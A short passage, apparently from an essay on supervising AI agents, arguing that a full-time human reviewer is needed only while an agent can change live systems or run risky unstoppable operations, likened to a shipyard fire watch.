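None of these conditions requires a permanent team. A shipyard needs a fire watch only during hot work, and a company could likewise assign a full-time reviewer only while an agent can change live systems. If the agent works on a copy of the code and waits at every risky step, the developer can review it as a side duty. If it moves customer records between live databases overnight and can't safely stop halfway, someone should watch it and do nothing else until it finishes.
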